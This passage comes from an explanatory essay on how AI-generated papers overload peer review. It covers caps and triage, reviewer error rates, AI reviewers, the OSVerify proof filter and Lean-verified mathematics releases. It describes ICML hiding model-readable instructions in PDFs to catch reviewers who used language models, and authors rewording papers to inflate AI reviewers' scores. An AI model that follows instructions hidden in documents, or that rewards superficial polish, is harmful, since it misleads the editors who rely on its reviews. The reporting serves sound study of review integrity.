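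| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer predicted the editors' decisions. Perhaps authors with weak papers are more likely to use AI, rather than AI making the papers worse, but the workload is the same either way.

They attribute nearly all the growth in volume to AI, but a detector can't establish that. A high score shows that AI probably wrote the abstract, but the author might have written and submitted the same paper without AI's help. The fall in human-written submissions suggests that this was often the case. Pangram also can't detect AI used for coding or background research, or show whether a paper's claims are valid.

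A comparison of business schools gives the causal claim some independent support. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by their publications in a fixed list of journals, and some schools then published much more in those journals. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had similar earlier records but had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the more responsive schools each sent *Organization Science* about 0.1 more papers a month than their matches, or a little over one a year. Almost all the extra papers showed AI writing. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference shrank to 0.067 and was only weakly significant.

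This journal also added editors, going from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60. That kept each person's load roughly level or reduced it, though some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. A journal can double its editors once to handle a 42% rise in submissions, but it would have to keep finding qualified volunteers if the growth continued.

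### Why overload leads to shallower reviews

Queueing theory shows what happens when the volunteers run out. Suppose papers reach a single reviewer at random, and the time each review takes also varies at random around an average of *s*. (The standard model assumes a Poisson process for arrivals and an exponential distribution for review times.) The load, *ρ*, is the average number of papers arriving per week multiplied by the average number of weeks each takes. As long as the load is below 1, the average time from a paper's arrival to its verdict is

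*W* = *s* / (1 − *ρ*).

If a review takes a week and the load is 80%, the average paper waits five weeks for its verdict. At 95% it waits 20 weeks, although arrivals have grown by less than a fifth. Waits grow this long because reviewers can't save idle time from a quiet week for a busy one. Work that arrives in large batches, like the 722 mathematics manuscripts from OpenAI, makes the waits longer.

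If arrivals then rise by 42%, as they did at *Organization Science*, and no reviewers are added, the load goes from 80% to 114%. The reviewer receives 1.136 papers a week and finishes one, so the backlog grows by about seven papers a year for as long as this continues.

Real reviewers rarely let that happen, because they can spend less time on each paper. If this reviewer cuts the average review from a week to 0.7 weeks, the load falls back to 80% and the average wait to about three and a half weeks, which is shorter than before the surge. An editor who watched only turnaround times would think things had improved. Conferences have even less room for a backlog, since they must decide on every paper before a fixed date. When they are short of reviewing capacity, they have to recruit more reviewers or accept less thorough reviews.

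Reviews show signs of becoming less thorough. The NeurIPS chairs noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, while staying silent or critical in private, and took this as a sign of fatigue. *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, by Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, explains that the conference had already begun penalising negligent reviewers because many authors had received late or poor reviews.

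Other reviewers have handed the work to a language model. An outside analysis estimated that AI generated 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, also a machine-learning conference. ICML 2026 tested for this more directly. It assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models, and none of them had asked for the more permissive policy. The organisers hid instructions in every submitted PDF, invisible to a person but readable by a model, to include two phrases in the review. The phrases were drawn at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion.

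*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 of these reviewers broke the ban in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. A person checked each flagged review, and the organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one at 0.0001. They rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the ban.

The 21% and 1% estimates could both be right, because the 1% is a minimum. ICML looked for model use only among reviewers who had promised not to use a model, but divided by all reviews, including those written under the permissive policy. Its method also worked only if someone gave the PDF to a model and pasted the answer more or less unchanged. The method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and models did not always follow the instructions.

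A machine-written review isn't necessarily shallow. AAAI 2026 openly added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, and the system finished in under a day. The accuracy of such reviews is a separate question. There is some evidence from *Organization Science* that AI-written reviews differ in substance. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each referee's habits, and found that AI-written reviews devoted a larger share of their words to theory and a smaller share to data. These reviews had no detectable effect on editors' decisions, possibly because the editors ignored them and did more of the judging themselves.

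NeurIPS has used hidden instructions too. Atito, a researcher who found one in her own paper, told The Transmitter that people blame reviewers because they are "the visible point of failure" (*Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*). The queueing example partly supports her view, since punishing careless reviewers may improve the reviews of those who stay but doesn't reduce the number of papers each of them has to read.

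### Ways of rationing review

Limiting submissions reduces the demand for review. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out what a reasonable rate is. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told The Insider that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Rejected papers therefore count towards the limit.

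A paper with several authors counts toward the cap only for the person who uploads it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the cap by taking turns uploading. In the cap's first month, submissions still rose to a record 42,152, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap.

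arXiv has also passed some of the checking to others. Moderators in its computer science section used to admit survey articles and position papers at their discretion. They now expect such papers to have passed peer review elsewhere first, because arXiv lacks the resources to check their quality in depth, as The Decoder reports. This spares the moderators and adds to the load on journals and conferences. A further rule suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) gives references to nonexistent papers as one kind of evidence, and notes a model left in the text as another. Moderators can confirm such traces quickly, but an author who deletes them can still submit a worthless paper.

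Journals ration expert review mainly by desk rejection. *Organization Science* rejected 48% of its submissions this way after ChatGPT's release, which saved its referees a lot of work. Editors base the decision on a brief reading, so it probably catches poor fit and weak framing better than errors deep in the analysis. AAAI uses a similar filter after a first round of review. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, by Cui, Dai and colleagues, describes how the conference matched 22,495 papers to 24,854 reviewers in the first phase, rejected papers with overwhelmingly negative reviews, and assigned additional reviewers only to the rest.

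Reciprocal reviewing tempts authors to approve one another's papers. AAAI's method from the previous year would have produced 950 pairs of reviewers who had asked for and were assigned each other's papers. Cui and colleagues eliminated these pairs with a new method that reduced the measured match between papers and reviewers' expertise by less than 3%.

Fees would make authors pay for some of the work they cause. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest a fee that rises with the number of papers an author has under review at once, so that an ordinary author would pay little. They worry about burdening researchers with little money and the few who produce a lot of good work. In effect, such a fee would partly replace the effort of writing a paper as a limit on submissions. It would have to be fairly high to deter a well-funded producer. FARS spent about $1,120 on each paper, so a flat fee of $100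 would have raised its costs by only 9%.

In a random audit, a journal or server would thoroughly check a small sample of papers and penalise authors whose work failed. Let *q* be the chance of an audit, *c* the catch rate (the share of invalid claims that a check rejects), *L* the penalty and *G* what an author gains from an invalid paper. The audit deters an author who weighs only these things if *qcL* is greater than *G*. With a 5% chance of audit and a catch rate of 60%, the penalty would have to be more than 33 times the gain. A penalty that large is hard to impose for a single paper, but a long suspension might come close.

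Audits would also provide an estimate of how much unchecked work is sound. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen papers failed, the failure rate among all unchecked papers would probably be between 21% and 39%, not counting errors the auditors missed.

### Choosing what to check

A random sample is a good way to measure quality but a poor way to prevent harm, since most of the papers it selects will matter little. An editor who wants to prevent harm can compare what a check is expected to save with what it costs. If a claim has a probability *p* of being invalid, and rejecting it would prevent harm *H*, then a check with catch rate *c* and cost *v* is worth making when

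*p* · *c* · *H* > *v*.

Suppose a check takes 20 hours and catches 60% of invalid claims. A widely used result has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is, other researchers will waste 1,000 hours on it. Checking it prevents 60 wasted hours on average. An obscure paper has a 50% chance of being wrong but would waste only 20 hours, so checking it prevents six. An editor choosing between them should check the widely used result, even though it is less likely to be wrong. This calculation leaves out the harm of wrongly rejecting valid claims.

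Zong and Zhang offer a fuller version, which also takes account of who does the checking. Their priority score for asking contributor *j* to check claim *i* at depth *ℓ* is proportional to

(Fit × Uncertainty × Value × Neglectedness × Independence × Marginal gain) / Expected cost.

Fit is the contributor's competence for the task. Uncertainty is how unsettled the evidence is, and value depends on the consequences of the claim being true or false. Neglectedness is higher when few people have checked the claim. Independence is lower for checkers who share a laboratory, code or an AI model with the authors. Marginal gain is what a check of this depth would add to earlier checks. The invented figures below compare one more reading of a famous paper with the first attempt to reproduce an ordinary one.

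| | Another reading of a famous paper | First reproduction of an ordinary paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Uncertainty | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Value | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Neglectedness | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Independence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Marginal gain | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost (hours) | 5 | 40 |
| Score | 0.0016 | 0.0035 |

The reproduction scores about twice as high, although it takes eight times as long and the paper matters less.

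Multiplying the factors has two drawbacks. Neglectedness and marginal gain overlap, because the first check of a claim usually adds the most, so the score may count the same fact twice. And if no available contributor is competent to check a claim, fit and therefore the score are close to zero, however dangerous the claim is. A system that ranked tasks only by this score would never show that it lacked the right experts. Zong and Zhang present the formula as a starting point and want pilot schemes to estimate each term. They would also label unchecked work "no qualified evaluation recorded", so that readers don't mistake its presence in the system for approval.

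Uncertainty is the hardest term to estimate before anyone has checked the claim. *The Verification Bottleneck*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, proposes a triage scheme that combines prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection. In a prediction market, people could trade contracts that pay $1 if a claim survives replication, and a price of 40 cents would suggest a 40% chance that it will. But someone has to replicate at least some of the claims to settle the bets, and few traders would study an obscure paper closely enough to price its claims accurately.

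Applying a statistical threshold takes much less work than expert review, since software can set aside results that fall short of a fixed standard of evidence. But it gives weak protection against automated searching. If none of the more than 30,000 accounting signals in Novy-Marx and Velikov's experiment had predicted anything, about 1,500 would still have passed the usual 5% test by chance. An editor would need to set a stricter threshold and know how many signals the researchers had tried.

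Anomaly detection flags papers whose data or text look unusual. It might catch clumsy fabrication, but it could also flag original work, and a template paper may look normal. Papers like those Degen traced are suspicious because they resemble one another too closely, so the software would have to compare whole batches to detect them.

### Who loses from rationing

One objection is that caps and triage protect established researchers. A large group can spread its uploads among its members, while a researcher working alone is limited to two a month. A survey by an unknown author has to be accepted by a journal before it can appear on arXiv. Tired editors may also rely on names and institutions they recognise. At *Organization Science*, the desk-rejection rate was about 32 percentage points higher for teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries, even after Gartenberg and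 colleagues allowed for readability and AI use. They can't tell how much of this gap reflects bias, since the papers may also have differed in topic or method.

A shortage of reviewers already favours well-known authors, because people who choose their own reading tend to choose familiar names. An explicit rule can counter this, as the neglectedness term in Zong and Zhang's score does. The arXiv cap should affect few newcomers, since most people don't write more than two papers a month.

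That answers the objection to the cap better than it answers the objection to triage. Triage by value or fit tends to favour popular subjects, because more depends on each claim and more people are competent to check it. A journal could compensate by reserving some reviewing time for papers drawn at random, but this would leave fewer hours for the claims most likely to do harm.

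## How often reviewers, human and machine, catch errors

A review protects readers only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with the paper. Researchers can measure how often reviewers notice errors by planting a known number of them in a paper.

In the 1990s, Fiona Godlee of the medical journal *BMJ* and two colleagues took a paper the journal was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average, the team reported in *JAMA* in 1998. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a detectable difference to this number. According to Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, nobody found more than five of the eight, and 16% found none.

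Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, ran a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. They sent everyone the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to the article *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training during the trial, either face to face or from a self-study package, but it helped only a little. A Cochrane review of 10 studies also concludes that training reviewers may slightly improve error detection.

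Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers also commonly overlook conclusions that go too far. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment with a fictitious manuscript in which 68% of reviewers didn't realise that the results didn't support the conclusions. Specialists rejected the AI agents' two papers for much the same flaw, but those specialists had already spent months on the same questions.

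An average reviewer finds between a quarter and a third of the serious errors in a paper. The share of bad papers they would reject is a different measure, because one fatal error is enough to reject a paper, and a reviewer who has found two errors out of nine may not list the rest.

A real paper may contain only one serious error, so it matters whether any reviewer notices it. If each of three reviewers has an independent 30% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. But some errors are much harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing an error if it is in the easier half of all errors, and no chance otherwise. The average is still 30%, but three reviewers would catch only 47% of errors, and adding more reviewers could never raise that above 50%.

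### Two committees judging the same papers

The NeurIPS conference has twice measured the reliability of its reviewing by giving a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second, from 2021, in which the organisers didn't tell the committees that anyone else was judging the same papers.

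| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If NeurIPS had rerun its reviewing with different people, about half of the accepted papers would have changed. In 2021, two of its committees reviewed the same set of papers and agreed even less about which were best. One committee picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both.

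NeurIPS ran experiments in 2014 and 2021 to measure how consistent its review decisions were. Decisions were no less consistent in 2021, even though the conference received more than five times as many submissions, which suggests that growth alone does not make reviewing worse. But both experiments took place before ChatGPT, when reviewers could still assume that somebody had worked hard on most of the papers they read.

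Much of the disagreement had little to do with validity. Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they removed generosity, shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variation. Scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones, so Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the conference was good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. However, citations measure influence, and researchers can cite an invalid paper for years.

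Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had handled the disputed papers why the committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a faulty proof, a flaw in the method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, judging that each had a fatal flaw. In two more cases, both committees found a flaw but disagreed on whether it was fatal.

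Even perfect agreement between reviewers wouldn't show that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers based on their number of references. The committees would always make the same decisions, but those decisions would be worthless.

### Fabricated references

A reference to a nonexistent paper should be among the easiest errors to catch, since anyone can look it up. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report at least 100 confirmed fabricated references. They appeared in 51 papers, each of which had gone to at least three reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. A month earlier, the company had found 50 in papers under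 review for ICLR 2026.

A tool may flag a real source as invented because its title is garbled, so the number of flagged references alone would exaggerate the problem. The number that someone has confirmed as invented is a minimum.

About 1% of the scanned NeurIPS papers contained a reference confirmed to be fabricated, which suggests that many reviewers don't look up references. They may be right to spend their time on other checks, since software can do this one for them. The reviewers' catch rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many fabricated references they spotted in papers that the conference then rejected or the authors corrected.

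Errors that get past reviewers tend to stay in print. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a search of 2.5 million papers that found fabricated references in 2,810, or about one in 890. Journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of those papers, none of them because of the fabricated references.

### What AI reviewers catch, and how authors can mislead them

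AI reviewers did poorly in early tests on deeper errors. On SPOT, a 2025 benchmark for automated checking of research, models found expert-confirmed errors in published papers, but with low precision (many of their reports were false alarms). Ma wrote in May 2026 that models' recall (the share of real errors they find) on such benchmarks was far below what a useful filter would need. The survey *AI for Auto-Research*, which covers work up to June 2026, found that the strongest models still miss hidden errors.

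More recent tools seem better, though much of the evidence is individual successes. By October 2026 Google had a paper checker called Deep Review, which *A review of Google's AI paper checker* (Byrnes, 2026) called "impressive, flawed, and historic". In mathematics, AI systems now find real mistakes in research papers that human experts and other AI systems had missed.

A review tool can do well on ordinary papers and still fail when authors write to raise its scores. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that superficial rewording could raise the scores AI reviewers gave a paper, including those for soundness, without changing the science. Such rewording can't make a paper more valid, so the soundness scores must partly measure how plausible it looks.

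Good writing also sways human reviewers, but an author usually gets only one attempt to persuade them and can't practice beforehand. If an AI reviewer is widely available, an author can keep rewriting until its verdict improves and only then submit. Gal also found the changes hard to tell from ordinary editing, so a journal could not easily screen for them.

### Why a second model may add little

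*Correlated errors* are mistakes that a checker shares with the producer or with another checker. Catalini and colleagues expect this problem when AI checks AI. For example, a model may use a false lemma in a proof, and a similar model may accept the proof because it also treats the lemma as true.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system writes 100 papers with one serious error in each, and a similar model checks them. This checker catches 80% of errors in work by unrelated authors. However, half of the errors in these papers come from false assumptions built into both models, and the checker misses all 50 of those. It catches 40 of the other 50, which leaves 60 bad papers rather than the 20 an editor might expect from the 80% rate.

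Of the remaining 60 errors, running the same checker again would catch at most 10, and only eight if it again finds 80% of the errors it can detect. A human referee who finds 30% of errors, including those the models share, would catch 18, which makes the referee more useful as a second checker despite being weaker overall.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* offers some evidence that having a model check the same work more times doesn't help it catch more errors. A Stanford team asked a model to judge the same mathematical solutions many times and counted its votes. Going from 16 votes to 64 lowered the catch rate from 41.4% to 39.7% on contest problems and left it at 35.6% on research problems. Extra votes cancel out random lapses, so the remaining misjudgements were ones the model made consistently.

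An early version of a paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years, contained a mistake that human reviewers missed. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI also missed it in 12 rounds of review. The Stanford team's own system, OSVerify, then found it. OSVerify also used leading commercial models to check research papers, so the earlier reviews may have failed partly because of how people had set them up. If so, changing the procedure can remove some correlated errors without a different model, though this is only one case.

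### Filtering candidates before experts read them

OSVerify filters the solutions AI systems propose before experts read them. It can pass an invalid solution, which wastes an expert's time, or reject a valid one, which may lose a discovery. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it works. If only 2% of solutions are valid, a filter that rejects everything is 98% accurate but finds none of the valid ones.

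The Stanford team therefore sets a limit, such as 5%, on the false-rejection rate (the share of valid candidates that the filter wrongly rejects), and then tries to make the catch rate as high as possible. "One-sided" in the paper's title refers to this unequal treatment of the two mistakes.

The paper also works out how much reading is left for the experts. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid. TNR, for true negative rate, is the catch rate, and FNR, for false negative rate, is the false-rejection rate. Of all candidates, a share *p*(1 − FNR) are valid and pass the filter, while a share (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) are invalid and pass it too. Experts have to read both groups. For each valid candidate the filter keeps, they therefore read

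1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR)) candidates.

The simplest way to build such a filter is voting. A model judges the whole solution 16 times, and the filter rejects the solution if enough judgements are negative. OSVerify instead separates finding a possible error from deciding whether it is real.

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and usually splits each part again. It looks for errors in the whole solution and in every part, with the full text always in view, and it is meant to suggest too many errors rather than too few.
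2. A second step, the validator, takes one suggested error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times for each suggestion.
3. The solution's score is the largest share of "serious" votes that any one suggestion received. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the filter rejects the solution.

One serious error is enough to sink a proof, which is why the score depends on the worst suggestion and not on an average.

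The team tested whether judging a specific error is easier than judging a whole solution. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad item above a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On research problems, the same model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging suggested errors. The 0.90 figure is less certain because a stronger AI model decided which suggested errors were serious.

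### How much reading the filter saves

The table below applies the formula to 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are valid, a share chosen for illustration. The team measured the catch rates on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, at a false-rejection rate of at most 5%. The calculation assumes that each filter wrongly rejects exactly 5% of valid candidates, so it keeps 19 of the 20.

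| Filter | Catch rate | Invalid candidates passed | Candidates read per valid one kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 980 | 50 |
| Voting | 38.4% | 604 | 33 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 290 | 16 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 102 | 6 |

For the last row, the team trained the validator on examples of suggested errors and rewarded it for correct verdicts. When both methods used about 128,000 tokens (units of text) per solution, OSVerify caught 86.2% of invalid solutions even without the trained validator, while voting caught 41.4%, so extra computing doesn't explain the improvement over voting.

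Even in the best row, five of every six candidates that reach an expert are invalid, so a solution that passes the filter is worth reading but still needs an expert to check it. The filter saves experts much less reading when most candidates are good. If half of them are valid, experts read about 1.6 candidates for each valid one after voting and 1.1 after the best version of OSVerify.

Results were weaker on a harder set of 94 solutions to research problems from the First Proof project. Voting caught 35.9% of the invalid solutions, OSVerify caught 58.0%, and OSVerify with the trained validator caught 62.3%. If 2% of candidates were valid, experts using even the trained version would have to read about 20 solutions for each valid one. Across three problem sets, OSVerify left experts an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than voting did, and 57% fewer with the trained validator.

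The team also ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. In all 11, it found nontrivial mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after revision. This is good evidence that the system can find subtle errors in real research. The test can't show how often OSVerify would report errors in a correct paper, because all 11 papers contained mistakes.

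### Whether the results would carry over

In the main tests, the team knew which solutions were valid. It deliberately used weak models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini, because it wanted to imitate research that is too hard for the checker, and stronger models might have solved the problems. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can catch, but are more useful for comparing OSVerify with voting.

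The correct labels were themselves hard to establish. In one of the problem sets, experts with PhD-level training had checked every step and marked 42 solutions as valid, but the team re-examined them and found that five were invalid. One of these dealt with a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The experts had accepted its false assumption that every cut inside the large rectangle must run all the way across it. If one wide rectangle is placed above two squares, for example, the cut between the squares stops at the wide rectangle.

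Another limitation is that the team chose the thresholds for its main results using the same solutions it was testing, so it knew which score would keep false rejections under 5%. A journal wouldn't know this. To see how much this mattered, the team set thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions and applied them to the original set. OSVerify wrongly rejected two of 50 valid solutions and caught 45 of 58 invalid ones, or 78%. Voting caught no invalid solutions because the model had voted unanimously against at least two of the 100 valid ones, and any threshold that accepted those would have accepted every solution.

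That is encouraging for OSVerify, but two rejections out of 50 are compatible with an underlying false-rejection rate of about 0.5% to 14%. The new threshold also came from the same contest. A threshold that suits Putnam solutions might reject far too many research proofs, which are longer and leave out more routine steps.

Journals in other fields would have to set their own thresholds using work they already know to be valid. Mathematicians can take official solutions from an archive, but a medical journal would need something like a hundred trials whose conclusions it could be sure of. Confirming those conclusions would take a lot of the expert checking that the filter is supposed to save.

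## What machine-checked proofs settled in the mathematics releases of 2026

A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so mathematicians who write proofs this way don't need a threshold. No other field has such a good automatic check. AI companies used it on hundreds of new results in 2026, and those results show how much work remains even when correctness is easy to establish.

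The companies used Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A Lean theorem has a statement and a proof. A very short example is

`theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

In Lean, the proof of `2 + 2 = 4` is `rfl`, which means that both sides compute to the same value. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. In a longer proof, every step has to follow from axioms, definitions or theorems that the kernel has already accepted, many of them from a shared library called Mathlib. An author can mark a gap with `sorry`, but Lean then reports the proof as incomplete.

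Writing such proofs used to take people years. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, recall that Georges Gonthier spent "a few years" on one part of the four-colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. AI systems can now translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, a process called autoformalisation. Clason and colleagues had AI agents write a library of more than 22,000 lines of Lean, and estimate that three months of one premium AI subscription would have covered all the work.

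### From First Proof to 722 manuscripts

At the start of 2026, people still judged AI-written proofs mainly by reading them. OpenAI sought expert feedback on its attempts at research problems from the First Proof project, which it presented in *first proof submissions*.

By August, OpenAI could also supply formal proofs. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). On 8 September the company announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Its agents took about 88 hours to find the result and another 17 to formalise and check it, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un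 model AI* (2026).

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27%.

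OpenAI warned that the manuscripts had reached different stages of verification and that some without Lean proofs might contain errors. A company representative said about 50% of the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The company wanted to advance human knowledge and help others make further progress, and it promised to pay for workshops on the major results.

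One such error appeared within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that the error had spread and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

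Other manuscripts in the release also depend on one another. One contains a 62-page argument that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. It uses two new results from the same release, so a mistake in either would leave a gap in the proof.

The Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had still withdrawn three manuscripts as of 12 November, none of which had a Lean proof. Around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. That would leave about 400 without any, and OpenAI has withdrawn fewer than 1% of those. The withdrawal rate is a minimum for the error rate, because most of those papers have had little outside checking, and OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined.

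It is hard to tell how many formal proofs OpenAI has added since the release. In October, Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for about 156 of the 372 problems (42%). The November figure of 45% is a share of papers, not problems, and it counts papers with only some Lean code, so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth.

Human review was slower than machine checking. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent user of Lean, looked through 30 manuscripts connected with his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports. He expected the community to take time to accept the results.

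A Lean proof can't settle every question about a result. The formal statement may differ from the intended theorem, the kernel may contain a bug, and the argument in the accompanying paper may be wrong. Even if all three are sound, it is possible that nobody understands the proof.

### Does the formal statement say what mathematicians meant?

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole project of machine-checked mathematics. In 1979, the two computer scientists argued with Alan Perlis as their co-author that a proof is part of a social process, in which mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. They now raise three objections, which they call specification, regress and utility.

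The specification objection is that someone must translate a problem into formal definitions before Lean can check anything. If an AI system gets one condition slightly wrong, it may produce a flawless proof of a different theorem. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. For a solid shaped like a picture frame, the result is 0. Euler had no way to exclude such shapes in 1750, and mathematicians needed about a century to find a definition that excluded them.

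Clason and colleagues ran into a similar problem when agents formalised textbook mathematics. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib returns an arbitrary "junk value" where a function has no sensible answer. For example, its ordinary dimension function returns 0 for an infinite-dimensional space. One lemma assumed that a space *V* had a larger dimension than a finite-dimensional space *U*. In the agents' version, an infinite-dimensional *V* had dimension 0 and failed this assumption, so the lemma no longer covered a case that the original did. The kernel correctly accepted the weaker lemma because it was true.

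This kind of error is easier to look for than an error in a proof, because the reviewer reads only the statement and the definitions it uses. One result in the October release limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the result takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging.

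A library takes more work, because every definition and theorem in it needs the same comparison. Clason and colleagues had personally reviewed 25 of the 51 theorems their library states in Lean. AI agents had reviewed everything, but not always reliably. One agent accepted an early definition that the human authors later had to replace. In one round, Claude Opus 5 judged 17 of 224 entries to be mismatches. After the authors gave each entry its own file, three rounds by a newer model found one mismatch in total. The reorganisation probably helped, though the change of model may have too.

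Automatic tests can catch some bad statements. Clason and colleagues required an example that satisfied each statement's assumptions, since a theorem with impossible assumptions can be proved but applies to nothing. This test showed that the assumptions of a well-known textbook theorem are much more restrictive than they look. The agents' first example for that theorem was an operator that sends everything to zero, and the problem came to light only when the researchers demanded a non-trivial one. The lemma about dimension would have passed even the stricter test, because spaces that satisfy its assumptions exist.

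On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the October release matched the original problems. A month later, the Xena Project noted that the tests it recommends for AI-generated Lean code had not been systematically applied to the release. A much smaller case suggests that these tests are worth doing. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the owners of a website applied them to 26 of their own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

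DeMillo and Lipton are right that the specification needs human attention. They also predict that, for truly interesting theorems, the work on definitions will never finish and provers will always report failure, but the nine-line statement about the zeta function is a counterexample.

### Can the kernel be wrong?

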